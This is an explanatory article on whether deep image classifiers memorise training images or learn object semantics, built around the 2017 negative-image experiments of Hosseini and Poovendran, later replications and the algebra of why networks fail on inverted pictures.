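# Do deep networks memorise images or learn what objects are? The conjecture drawn from negative images

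## The 2017 conjecture and what its words mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "truck" or "the digit 7". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn the task from thousands or millions of labelled examples. In March 2017, Hossein Hosseini and Radha Poovendran of the University of Washington tested small deep networks on photographic negatives of pictures that the networks labelled correctly. The networks mislabelled nearly all the negatives. Based on this result, Hosseini and Poovendran conjectured in *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images* (2017) that networks "merely trained on raw data" memorise their inputs and do not recognise the semantics of objects. Object semantics here means whatever makes a picture a picture of a given kind of thing, regardless of colour, brightness or position.

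Researchers use "memorise" in at least four senses and "learn semantics" in about three, so a finding that settles the conjecture in one sense can leave it open in another.

### How a classifier learns

A greyscale picture reaches the network as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Three collections of pictures recur in this debate. MNIST holds handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each, in ten classes such as bird, cat and ship. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) holds photographs of 43 kinds of road sign.

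The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and sets a negative one to zero. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit takes the whole previous layer as input. A convolutional network (CNN) uses filters, small grids of weights, often three by three, that slide over the picture and compute the same weighted sum at every position. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a high value wherever the picture goes from light to dark, from left to right. Many networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations by their mean and variance, computed over the small batches of pictures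 used in training.

During training, an algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent, runs labelled pictures from a training set through the network, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set, which normally comes from the same source but contains pictures not used in training. If the test pictures differ in kind from the training pictures, there is a distribution shift. One way to prepare for such differences is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training pictures (moved, mirrored, recoloured) under their original labels. It aims for invariance, which means that the network gives the same output when the input changes in a way that doesn't affect its label.

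A negative image replaces every pixel value x with 1 − x. A row of pixels with values 0, 0.2 and 0.9 becomes 1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the steps between neighbours change from +0.2 and +0.7 to −0.2 and −0.7. Every edge therefore keeps its position and strength, but its lighter and darker sides swap. Vision scientists call this a reversal of contrast polarity. In a colour picture, the formula applies to each of the three channels, so pure red becomes cyan.

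### The argument of March 2017

Hosseini and Poovendran argue from three premises. First, a negative keeps the structure and semantics of the original image. Second, people recognise negatives, often easily; the March paper assumes this, and the later version supports it with a small experiment. Third, networks do not recognise negatives; their accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. The negatives in this test were made from the training images, which the networks labelled almost perfectly in regular form, so unfamiliar handwriting or an odd traffic sign cannot explain the failure. Hosseini and Poovendran conclude that the networks have memorised the inputs and have not learned what the objects are. They state this more firmly in the abstract than in the closing section, where the networks "possibly only memorize the inputs".

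The argument depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that anything that grasps an object's semantics will still recognise the object after any change to the image that people can tolerate. The second is that a network without this grasp can only have memorised its training images. But a network might have learned a rule that holds for every MNIST digit ever collected, such as that a 7 is a light bar joined to a light slanting stroke on a dark background. This rule does not depend on any particular training picture, but it fails on a negative. Also, nothing in a training set of regular images indicates that a picture and its negative share a label.

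Hosseini and Poovendran offer an account of how networks that memorise could still classify new pictures accurately. They start from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which found that networks have enough capacity to memorise a whole training set. A network's output also changes smoothly around a training picture, so a small random disturbance seldom alters the label. Test pictures come from the same distribution as training pictures, so most lie close to some of them. With a large training set, the network can associate each test picture with one or several training pictures of the same class. A negative lies far from its original, so the network can no longer make this association.

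The paper does not define "raw data". The discussion suggests it means pictures and labels alone, since the proposed remedy is to import general concepts, such as shape and colour, from other models.

### The rewording of August 2017

Five months later, Baicen Xiao and Mayoore Jaiswal had joined as co-authors, and the paper had new experiments, a new title and a new conjecture. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) conjecture that "current training methods do not effectively train models to generalize the concepts". They published this version at a machine-learning conference in Cancún that December.

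The later version drops the claim about chance-level accuracy, because the new networks did much worse on negatives than on regular images but still better than guessing. It says that networks "perform poorly" at recognising semantics, where the earlier version said they cannot do it. The word "memorize" no longer appears in the abstract or the conclusion. The later version now attributes the failure to the training methods, which leaves room for the same kind of network to do better under different training. It also adds a caveat to the first premise, that in a dataset with very many closely related classes, such as the large photograph collection ImageNet, turning a picture into a negative might change its correct label.

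The August version withdraws memorisation as its main conjecture but keeps it as the supposed cause. Its introduction still holds that current training methods "push the network to memorize the inputs", and its discussion repeats almost word for word the March account of test pictures lying near training pictures. It softens one claim, saying that a network "might not be able to" classify a picture that is far from its original, where the March version said "cannot".

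Hosseini's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2019), repeats the claim that current training causes networks to memorise. Shortly before, on the same page, it reports that CNNs "can indeed learn to be invariant to color, when properly tuned". The two statements are compatible if ordinary training leads networks to memorise but the right data can prevent this. They rule out any reading in which CNNs cannot learn the invariance at all.

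### Four senses of "memorise"

Taken literally, memorising the inputs means storing the training pictures in the weights in a form that someone could read back out. This does happen. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) trained MLPs on 500 pictures and then recovered a large portion of those pictures from the weights alone. They used a theoretical result that, after long training, the weights of certain networks approach a weighted sum of terms, one for each training picture nearest the boundary between the classes. Starting from random noise, they adjusted a set of candidate pictures until the sum computed from them matched the actual weights. The same networks could also label new pictures, correctly sorting 88.0% of new MNIST digits into odd and even and 77.6% of new CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and vehicles. *Reconstructing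 Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) extends reconstruction to individual training pictures of CNN classifiers.

Knowing that a network has stored its training pictures is not enough to predict how it will treat their negatives. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) study a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained, and try to recover the training pictures from its weights. With ReLU units, their procedure sometimes returned the negative of a training picture instead of the picture itself, so the information it got from the weights did not always determine which of the two had been in the training set. "Negative" there means a reversed sign, which is the same as replacing each pixel value x with 1 − x if mid-grey counts as zero: (1 − x) − ½ = −(x − ½).

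Zhang and colleagues used "memorising" in a different sense, to mean fitting arbitrary labels. They gave the CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels, and standard networks still learned every one, while accuracy on new pictures stayed at chance. Fitting labels takes far fewer adjustable parameters than storing pictures. In a model by Iurada and colleagues, fitting the labels of n pictures takes about n parameters, whereas recovering the pictures takes well over n times d, where d is the count of numbers per picture. For 100 CIFAR-10 pictures the two thresholds are 100 and 307,200. Both versions of the 2017 paper cite Zhang and colleagues for their claim about memorising, but a capacity to fit random labels does not show what a network does with true ones. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real data with training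 on noise and concluded that networks "do not just memorize real data". The capacity to fit arbitrary labels also does not predict whether a network will recognise negatives.

In a narrower sense, memorising means depending on single examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines a learning algorithm as memorising the label of a training example if it gets that example right after training on it but probably would not have done so without it. Feldman notes that the difference the example makes to the chance of a correct answer, averaged over the training set, has the same expected value as the gap between training and test accuracy. The March network labelled nearly all its MNIST training digits and over 99% of the test digits correctly, so the average must have been around one percentage point. Such dependence can hardly explain why the network fails on more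 than nine negatives in ten. A model can also store an example without depending on it much. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports that in a small language model near-duplicates sharply lower an example's score on this measure, because the model can learn the text from the copies, although the text remains almost fully extractable.

That leaves matching new inputs to near neighbours, which Hosseini and Poovendran themselves describe. Arpit and colleagues name the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new picture the label of the most similar training pictures, as the model case of a memorising algorithm. Suppose every pixel is either black or white, as is nearly true of MNIST, where the digits are light strokes on a dark background. Let W be the number of white pixels in a negative, T the number of white pixels in a training digit, and O the number of pixels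 where that digit's strokes overlap those of the original. The negative and the training digit then differ in W − T + 2O pixels, so the closest match is a thickly written digit whose strokes avoid those of the original. A rule that compares raw pixels would therefore tend to avoid the right class and concentrate its answers on a few thickly written digits. This is a more specific prediction than the random labelling that the March paper describes.

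Matching raw pixels works well on MNIST, where *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the dataset's web page, lists an error rate of 5.0%. On CIFAR-10 it reaches only about 40% accuracy, according to *Cs231n Intro To Image Classification*, a copy of Stanford course notes. The CNNs of Zhang and colleagues reached 76 to 86% on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, and their MLPs reached 50 to 53%. If CNNs match neighbours, then, they must use a learned measure of similarity. Such a measure could in principle count a picture and its negative as close, even if their pixel values are far apart.

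The premise that test pictures lie near training pictures has also been tested. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, examined how often a test picture falls inside the convex hull of the training set, the region that contains every weighted average of training pictures. In spaces of more than about a hundred dimensions, this almost never happens. It is hardly more common inside a trained network. With 30 of the 512 internal dimensions of a network trained on ImageNet, no CIFAR-10 test picture fell within the hull. A picture can still be close to the hull when it is outside it, and *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) finds real test pictures much closer to the hull than random data would be. The premise holds in this sense, but the sense is too loose to show that closeness explains why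 networks classify test pictures correctly.

Attri and Guth (2026) tested this more directly in *Memorization in image classification* by training 20 CNNs from different random starting weights on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. If memorising networks gave each new picture the label of its nearest training picture, and all used the same measure of similarity, they should agree on new pictures. They disagreed, and grew more confident as they did so, whereas 20 networks trained on the true labels largely agreed. A shared lookup rule, the simplest form of the neighbour account, therefore does not describe networks even when memorising is all they can do, though each memorising network might still follow its own measure of similarity that depends on its starting weights.

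### Three senses of "learning semantics"

The March paper uses the ideas of recognising semantics, learning structures, generalising concepts and understanding objects interchangeably. The most testable reading is behavioural, that a network has learned the semantics of a class if its output stays the same under changes that don't alter the class. A test on negatives directly measures one such invariance. Failure shows that the network lacks that invariance, but not whether it lacks others, such as invariance to position or size. This reading also requires deciding which changes don't alter the class, and Hosseini proposes in the dissertation to use the human visual system as the guide.

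"Semantics" may instead refer to the network's internal representations. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) looked for the images that most strongly activate a given unit, or a given random combination of units, in a late layer. In an MNIST network, one unit picked out digits with a round lower stroke, and random combinations picked out equally coherent groups. The paper inferred that semantic information sits in the layer's activity as a whole more than in single units. Even if a network has semantics in this sense, we can't firmly predict how it will classify negatives. The layers might encode the shape of a negative 7 well while the final step, fitted only to regular images, mislabels it, or the representation might form only for regular images.

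The strictest reading requires the network to use the features that people use. Correct labels cannot establish this. *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) gives the analogy of someone who correctly tells whether a sealed box holds water or ice by feeling how cold the outside is, without looking inside. Cats and dogs differ in many surface statistics that a classifier could use without understanding what a cat is. The paper therefore proposes building classes that match in all local statistics and differ only as wholes, such as closed outlines and outlines broken by flipping one pixel. Negatives address the same problem differently, by changing surface values while leaving outlines in place. If people relied on outlines alone, a network that shared their features would label negatives as accurately as regular images. To the extent that people also rely on which side of an edge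 is lighter, such a network would lose some accuracy too. On this reading, the right standard for a network is human accuracy on the same negatives, and perfect invariance would be a departure from that standard.

### Semantic adversarial examples

Hosseini and Poovendran called the misclassified negatives semantic adversarial examples, their term for any transformed input that represents the same object as the original to a human observer but that the model misclassifies. The name comes from the adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues, which are pictures with a change too slight for people to notice. To make one of these earlier examples, an attacker takes a picture x and a wrong label l and searches for the smallest change r that makes the network assign l to x + r, with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1.

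Slight changes and negatives differ most plainly in size. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, and average distortions of 0.058 to 0.14 were enough to reduce their MNIST classifiers to zero accuracy. The negative of a purely black-and-white digit has a distortion of 1, the largest possible. An attacker finds a slight change by a search that exploits the particular network or a similar one, but can make a negative with the fixed formula 1 − x, without knowledge of any network. A slight change exposes instability near a known picture, while a negative tests whether the network generalises to a distant picture of the same thing.

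Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) gave a formal version a year later in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. They write F for the classifier and Ω for the human visual system and, given a picture x, look for a picture x* with Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x). They also count an ordinary picture that the network misclassifies as an adversarial example with zero perturbation. Strictly, their formula excludes that case, since an unchanged picture gets an unchanged label, but the March wording covers it because it requires only a wrong classification. Under the wider definition, every imperfect classifier has semantic adversarial examples, so their existence alone is not a sign of memorisation.

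Their 2018 examples are colour shifts, which change the hue and colourfulness of a whole picture but keep its brightness. A CNN that labelled 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly got only 5.7% right when the attacker could try up to 1,000 shifts per picture. A single random shift of hue fooled it on just over 14% of pictures, so most of the drop comes from searching for a shift that works. A network that other researchers had trained to withstand slight perturbations got only 8.4% right under the same attack, which suggests that protection against slight perturbations carries over poorly to colour shifts.

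Ω stands for human vision, so people judge whether a transformed picture qualifies as a semantic adversarial example. Hosseini and Poovendran concede in the 2018 paper that negatives are "less recognizable to humans" than colour-shifted pictures. Given this and the caveat about ImageNet, negatives qualify most clearly for digits and road signs, and less clearly for datasets where changing the colour can turn one class into another.

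## Tests of classifiers on negative images

Several groups have used MNIST to run the test behind the 2017 conjecture. Their networks all labelled about 99% of regular digits correctly, but only about 7% to 48% of the negatives.

### The March 2017 test

Hosseini and Poovendran used one small CNN design for both MNIST and the German road signs. It has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters of three by three pixels, and a max-pooling layer, which keeps the highest value in each small patch. Two layers of 200 ReLU units follow, then a softmax layer, which turns the final sums into a probability for each class. For the road signs, they shrank every picture to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels and applied histogram equalisation, which spreads the brightness values roughly evenly from black to white.

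The MNIST network labelled 99.20% of regular test digits correctly, but only 6.68% of the negatives of its 50,000 training digits. The road-sign network scored 95.63% on regular test images and 4.39% on negatives of training images.

The score on MNIST negatives is too low for random guessing, although Hosseini and Poovendran describe the networks as mapping negatives "randomly to one of the output classes". Random guessing would label about 5,000 of the 50,000 negatives correctly, give or take a hundred or so, but the network labelled only about 3,340 correctly. Even a network that always answered with the same digit would do better, since each digit makes up at least 9% of the dataset. The network's answers must therefore have depended on which digit the negative showed, in a way that made the correct answer less likely. *Symmetry constrained machine learning* (2018) gives a mathematical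 reason to expect this in some networks without biases (the constants that units usually add to their sums), because these networks must mislabel the negative of any digit they label correctly.

The road-sign score is harder to judge because the 43 classes differ in size. Guessing every class equally often gives 1/43, or about 2.33%, the chance level in the March paper. Guessing common signs more often gives a higher score, and the August version reports 3.76% for a random classifier. The March network's 4.39% is not far above that. The negatives in the March test had much the same mix of light and dark as the originals, because the brightness values were evenly spread and remain so when every x becomes 1 − x. A change in overall brightness therefore can't explain the failure on road signs, though it might contribute on MNIST, where a mostly black picture becomes mostly white.

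Hosseini and Poovendran also tested four "robust" versions of each network, trained on regular images and adversarial examples in which the change to any pixel was capped at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. On MNIST negatives the four versions scored 6.72%, 3.89%, 6.24% and 16.69%, with a large rise only at the highest cap. On road signs, accuracy rose steadily with the cap, from 7.07% to 13.54%. The networks with the highest cap did best on both datasets, though they still mislabelled more than four negatives in five. Their better accuracy is perhaps unsurprising, because a change of 0.5 can turn a black or white pixel mid-grey, halfway to its negative.

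### The August 2017 tests

For the second version of the paper, Hosseini and colleagues switched to negatives of test images and to better-known designs. On MNIST they used LeNet-5, a CNN from 1998 with three convolutional layers. For CIFAR-10 and the road signs they used versions of VGG, a family of deeper CNNs built from three-by-three filters. They cut these down to between five and nine layers.

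| Network | Training data | Accuracy on regular test images | Accuracy on negative test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST with shifts and reflections | 99.25% | 12.38% |
| VGG, 5 layers | CIFAR-10 | 78.24% | 38.55% |
| VGG, 6 layers | CIFAR-10 | 80.86% | 41.66% |
| VGG, 7 layers | CIFAR-10 | 82.78% | 45.51% |
| VGG, 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 83.17% | 46.16% |
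| VGG, 9 layers | CIFAR-10 | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| VGG, 8 layers | Road signs, colour | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| VGG, 8 layers | Road signs, greyscale | 98.12% | 12.29% |

All of these scores are above chance, which is 10% for MNIST and CIFAR-10, though the augmented LeNet-5 scored only just above it. The road-sign networks scored about three times the random classifier's 3.76%.

Hosseini and colleagues used a confusion matrix, a table of how often each digit received each label, to see what kind of mistakes LeNet-5 made. On regular images, nearly all the answers fell on the diagonal, where label and digit agree. On negatives, the network recognised some digits but answered 4 or 6 too often. A network that matched raw pixels would also favour a few digits, but it would tend to avoid the right one, whereas LeNet-5 chose the right one more than three times as often as chance.

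Accuracy on negatives also tended to fall as training went on, while accuracy on regular test images stayed close to accuracy on the validation images, which the researchers had held out of training. Hosseini and colleagues say that the model "seems to overfit to distribution of the training data". Overfitting usually means that a network improves on its training examples but gets worse on new ones from the same source. Here accuracy on new regular images did not fall, so a growing dependence on particular training pictures is not the obvious cause. A network that came to rely more heavily on cues shared by all regular images would produce the same pattern.

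The augmentation result supports the same conclusion. Hosseini and colleagues added shifted and mirrored copies of the MNIST training digits, expecting the network to generalise better. Accuracy on regular test digits hardly changed, but accuracy on negatives fell from 34.65% to 12.38%, and several repeats gave similar results. If the network failed on negatives because it relied on individual training pictures, more varied pictures should have helped or at least done no harm. The added copies were all still light digits on a dark background, so they gave the network more evidence that light strokes on dark are what matter and none that the reverse is possible. Mirrored digits are also an odd choice, since people don't write them, and the paper doesn't separate their effect from that of the shifts.

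Hosseini and colleagues conclude from the CIFAR-10 results that deeper networks better capture the important features of the training images. From five layers to nine, accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points on negatives and 5.8 on regular images. The evidence for an effect of depth is weaker than this steady rise suggests, because the paper doesn't report how much accuracy varied between training runs. In a follow-up, *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues trained a network almost identical to the eight-layer one, but with one extra fully connected layer. It averaged 38.7% on CIFAR-10 negatives over five runs, against 46.16% in the August paper. This 7.5-point difference between nearly identical designs is not much smaller than the 9.3-point gain from five layers to nine.

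The last two experiments in the August paper tested how quickly networks learn to recognise negatives when trained on them. In the first, Hosseini and colleagues took networks already trained on regular MNIST digits or road signs and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on varying numbers of negatives alone. Accuracy on negatives rose with the number of negatives, while accuracy on regular images declined. In the second, they trained networks from scratch on negatives only. These needed more negatives than the fine-tuned networks to do equally well, though the difference shrank as the number of negatives grew.

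The fine-tuned networks' head start suggests that some of what they had learned from regular images was also useful for negatives, even though they could not yet label them. Memorised regular images would help little if the network could use them only by matching pixels. Networks trained from scratch on negatives had low accuracy on regular images, although it improved with more training data. Regular images are therefore not inherently easier, and a network does badly on whichever polarity is missing from its training data.

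### The explanation by diversity

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how much the pictures within each class vary. CIFAR-10 contains birds of many colours, so a network trained on it must learn to ignore colour to some extent, which also helps with negatives. Pictures of the same road sign look much alike, so a network can rely on their exact colours or grey values. MNIST digits differ in handwriting but are always light on dark. Training on colour pictures does not help by itself, since the colour and greyscale road-sign networks scored almost the same.

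Mid-tones may also help explain the relatively good results on CIFAR-10. A pixel of 0.4 becomes 0.6 in the negative, a much smaller change than from 0 to 1. Photographs contain many mid-tones and MNIST digits contain few, so a CIFAR-10 negative is usually closer to its original than an MNIST negative is. But the road signs are photographs too, and the networks did far worse on their negatives than on CIFAR-10 negatives. Diversity explains that difference more easily than mid-tones do.

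Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi (2021), in *PowerLinear Activation Functions with application to the first layer of CNNs*, made a closer comparison by training ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, on each of two datasets with the same ten classes. These were MNIST and greyscale versions of the Street View House Numbers (SVHN), which are photographs of digits on buildings. The MNIST network scored 11.36% on negatives, while the SVHN network scored 92.92%, against 94.51% on regular images. Dark digits on a light background were much more common in the SVHN training data, but there were evidently enough light digits on dark backgrounds for the network to learn both polarities. The datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate polarity completely, but a gap of more than 80 points is hard to attribute to anything else.

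This result also gives "diversity" a more specific meaning. SVHN contains the variation that the test on negatives requires, whereas the birds in CIFAR-10 vary in colour but do not come in matched light and dark pairs. The diversity explanation is therefore close to saying that the MNIST networks were never trained on images with reversed contrast.

Training images do not have to vary in exactly the same way as the test images to help, however. In *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features*, Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023) coloured MNIST digits in three ways, without reversing their contrast: all green; each digit red, green or blue; and each digit with a red, a green and a blue horizontal band. They trained copies of one CNN, with identical starting weights, on each set. The network trained only on green digits classified 99% of green digits correctly but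 only 21% of the banded ones. The network trained on digits of a single random colour classified 97% of the banded ones correctly, although no digit in its training set had more than one colour. With Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the corresponding scores on banded pictures were 25% and 85%.

The green-only network scored 40% on digits that were each red, green or blue. A third of these were green, and if it got 99% of those right, it must have got only about 10% of the red and blue ones right, which is the chance level. Red and blue values were zero in every training picture, so the error signal could not adjust the weights attached to them. The network therefore processed red digits with weights still at their random starting values. This failure is not evidence for or against memorisation, because no network could have learned to handle red from those pictures.

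### An informal replication

In April 2017, a programmer tried to reproduce the March result for MNIST and described the attempt in a blog post. The programmer built the network from the March paper's description and guessed missing details, such as the size of the pooling patches and the training algorithm. After 20 passes through 60,000 training digits, the network correctly labelled 99.10% of regular test digits and 47.64% of their negatives. The March paper reported 6.68% for negatives.

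The programmer also tried changing each pixel value x to −x, without adding 1. Accuracy fell to 13.49%, 34 percentage points lower than on negatives. These images have the same edges as negatives, with the same reversed polarity, but every pixel value is lower by 1. The difference in accuracy therefore came from a uniform shift in brightness that changes no shapes. The values of −x run from −1 to 0, outside the range the network had seen in training, whereas the values of 1 − x stay inside it.

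The programmer made a "robust" version by adding random noise of up to 0.5 in either direction to each training pixel. This network scored 54.97% on negatives, while the March network with a cap of 0.5 scored 16.69%. The two scores are not comparable, because the March network used adversarial training instead of random noise.

The blog post reports one informal run of each network, and guesses about the design may account for some of the difference, so it can't establish 48% as the correct figure. But it shows that someone who followed the published description in good faith could get a result seven times as high.

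### Why the MNIST results differ so much

Later researchers who trained ordinary CNNs on regular MNIST digits mostly got scores between these two. Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021) provide the most informative replication in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, because they trained the same design six times and reported the spread of their scores.

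| Test on MNIST | Network | Accuracy on regular images | Accuracy on negative images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran, March 2017 | CNN with two convolutional layers | 99.2% | 6.7% |
| Blog post, April 2017 | Same description | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Hosseini and colleagues, August 2017 | LeNet-5 | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2018 | Small VGG, average of five runs | 99.5% | 28.3% |
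| Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi, 2021 | ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 11.4% |
| Babaiee and colleagues, 2021 | Plain CNN, average of six runs | 99.1% | 29.0% |

In the six runs by Babaiee and colleagues, accuracy varied by ±0.2 points on regular digits but by ±10.1 points on negatives. Chance events in training, such as the random starting weights, therefore account for a good part of the range in the table, but probably not all of it, since the March score is about 22 points below the six-run average and the April score is about 19 points above it.

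Normalisation also affects the score. The 2018 network scored 28.3% with batch normalisation and 12.2% without it. Normalisation had a similar effect in the colour experiments. When Elavarthi and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which rescales activations within each picture instead of across a batch, the green-only network's score on banded digits rose from 21% to 47%. The length of training matters too, given the decline Hosseini and colleagues saw as training went on. The March paper used negatives of training digits and the others used negatives of test digits, but this difference can hardly matter, because networks label regular digits from the two sets almost equally well.

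Networks with similar scores can behave differently. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 digits, so a network that always answered "1" would get 11.35% right. ResNet-18 got 11.36%. That may be a coincidence, but it is what one would see if the network labelled nearly every negative "1" instead of guessing at random.

Accuracy on partial negatives varies similarly between network designs. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) introduced a collection of altered digits, also called MNIST-C, for testing classifiers. They chose 15 of the 31 kinds of alteration they considered, leaving out inversion of the whole picture but keeping inversion of a vertical stripe down the middle. A simple CNN still labelled 91.47% of the striped digits correctly. A capsule network, whose units work in groups, got 30.30%, and a generative model, which classifies a picture by how well each class could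 have produced it, got 24.39%. All three scored about 99% on regular digits. Extra variety in training did not reliably help here either. When Mu and Gilmer trained the simple CNN further on the 30 other alterations, including inversion of the whole picture, its accuracy on striped digits fell to 75.36%.

In all these tests, training on regular digits adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on regular digits. Many sets of weights do this equally well but can give quite different answers on negatives, so chance and small details of design determine the score on negatives.

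Despite this instability, an ordinary CNN trained only on regular MNIST digits mislabelled more than half of the negatives in every test. Ordinary training on MNIST therefore does not reliably produce invariance to reversed contrast. The evidence doesn't support the March paper's stronger claim that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing, because this happened with only some networks. One run of each design is also too little evidence to rank the two. The drop after augmentation is more trustworthy because it was 22 points and recurred in several repeats.

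Accuracy on negatives is a poor measure of memorisation. Babaiee and colleagues added fixed filters to their CNN, some responding to light spots on dark surroundings and others to dark spots on light ones. With the same training digits, accuracy on negatives rose from 29.0% to 93.9%. Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi replaced the ReLU in the first layer of ResNet-18 with a function whose output stays the same when the sign of its input is reversed. They also scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so that a negative reverses every pixel's sign. The first layer therefore responds identically to a picture and its negative, and the network scored 99.48% on both. It would have scored the same on both even if its later layers had stored every training digit.

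## Why a network trained on ordinary images fails on negatives

Algebra shows that the simplest image classifiers can't label both images and their negatives correctly. Deeper networks can, but training on ordinary images does little to teach them how.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier has no hidden layers. For each class k it has a list of weights w_k, one per pixel, and a bias b_k. It gives a picture x the score

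s_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k,

where w_k·x is the weighted sum of the pixel values. The class with the highest score is the answer. With a softmax function on top, which doesn't change the order of the scores, the model is a softmax classifier.

If Σw_k stands for the sum of the weights for class k, the score of the negative is

s_k(1 − x) = Σw_k − w_k·x + b_k = Σw_k + 2b_k − s_k(x).

For each class k, the negative's score is a constant, Σw_k + 2b_k, minus the original's score. If this constant is the same for all classes, the ranking reverses, and the class that scored highest on the original scores lowest on the negative.

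For example, a linear classifier with no biases might score a two-pixel image for two classes, using weights (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. An image with pixel values (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.9 for the first class and 0.2 for the second, so the classifier picks the first. Its negative, (0.1, 0.8), scores 0.1 and 0.8, so the classifier picks the second. Each class's weights sum to 1, so each new score is 1 minus the old one.

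Unequal biases can correct the errors on one class's negatives but cause errors on other classes. With a bias of 0.8 for the first class, the picture scores 1.7 against 0.2 and its negative scores 0.9 against 0.8, so both are assigned to the first class. But the picture (0.2, 0.9), which was assigned to the second class without the bias, now scores 1.0 against 0.9 and is assigned to the first.

A linear classifier cannot avoid this trade-off. The average of a class's scores on a picture and on its negative is Σw_k/2 + b_k, which is also its score on a uniform mid-grey picture. A class that scores highest on both the picture and its negative must therefore score highest on mid-grey, and only one class can do that. On MNIST, a linear classifier can therefore label both a picture and its negative correctly for at most one of the ten digits.

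Hosseini and colleagues (2018) trained a softmax classifier on regular MNIST digits, and it scored 0% on negatives, well below chance. The algebra explains this result if the ten constants were nearly equal. A negative would then get the right label only if the right digit had the lowest of the ten scores on the regular picture, which rarely happens in a working classifier.

Training on negatives as well does not solve the problem. When Hosseini and colleagues did this, the softmax classifier labelled only about 15% of its own training pictures correctly. They explain that no linear classifier can separate the classes, but a stronger result can be derived. Replacing every w_k with −w_k and every b_k with b_k + Σw_k produces a classifier that gives each picture the score the old one gave its negative, so the two have the same total error on a training set that contains both. Cross-entropy,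 the usual measure of error in training, is convex for linear classifiers, so averaging the two gives a third that is at least as good, and its weights are all zero. A linear classifier that minimises this error can therefore give every picture the same label, the most common digit, which would be right about 11% of the time.

A similar limit applies to the last layer of a deeper network, which is usually linear. *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity* (2023) considers a network in which reversing the contrast reverses the sign of every input to the last layer. The only output that is the same for an image and its negative is then a constant, which carries no information about the picture. Useful invariance has to come from a nonlinear step earlier in the network.

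### Edge filters and ReLU

The first layer of a CNN applies the same arithmetic to small patches. For example, the filter (−1, 0, 1) measures how much lighter the right side of a patch is than the left. Its response is 0.9 for a row of pixels 0, 0.2 and 0.9, and −0.9 for the negative of that row, 1, 0.8 and 0.1. Without a bias, any filter whose weights sum to zero reverses the sign of its response on a negative, because the response to the negative, Σw − w·x, reduces to −w·x.

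ReLU sets negative responses to zero, so a unit that was active at an edge in the original image becomes inactive at the same edge in the negative, and units that respond to the opposite polarity become active. The second layer therefore receives a different pattern of activity, although the edges are in the same places.

A second filter with weights −w recovers the lost response. If the next layer adds the two outputs, it gets

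ReLU(w·x) + ReLU(−w·x) = |w·x|,

which is the same for w·x and −w·x. If the network combines all its first-layer filters in such pairs, its output is exactly the same for a picture and its negative, whatever the later layers compute.

The next layer can also give the two outputs different weights, a and c. With r for w·x, the result is

a·ReLU(r) + c·ReLU(−r) = ½(a + c)|r| + ½(a − c)r.

The first term stays the same in the negative and the second changes sign. The pair's output is therefore unchanged if a = c and changes sign if a = −c. So a network with opposite filters can recognise negatives, but it won't necessarily do so.

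A small network can also handle both polarities without such pairs. *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity* trained tiny CNNs to measure the radius (half the width) of a light or dark bar centred in a row of 32 pixels. A network with one filter and one convolutional layer had a typical error of 0.54 pixels when it was trained and tested on light bars only. With bars of both polarities, however, the error was 1.51 pixels, and the network often gave the average radius whatever the bar's size. Its training data included both polarities, so missing data can't explain the failure.

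The paper then shows by construction that a second convolutional layer is enough. The first layer measures changes in brightness, and the second keeps only the changes from light to dark. This leaves the right edge of a light bar and the left edge of a dark one. Both edges are equally far from the centre, so a final layer that measures this distance gives the correct radius for both bars.

### Opposite filters in trained networks

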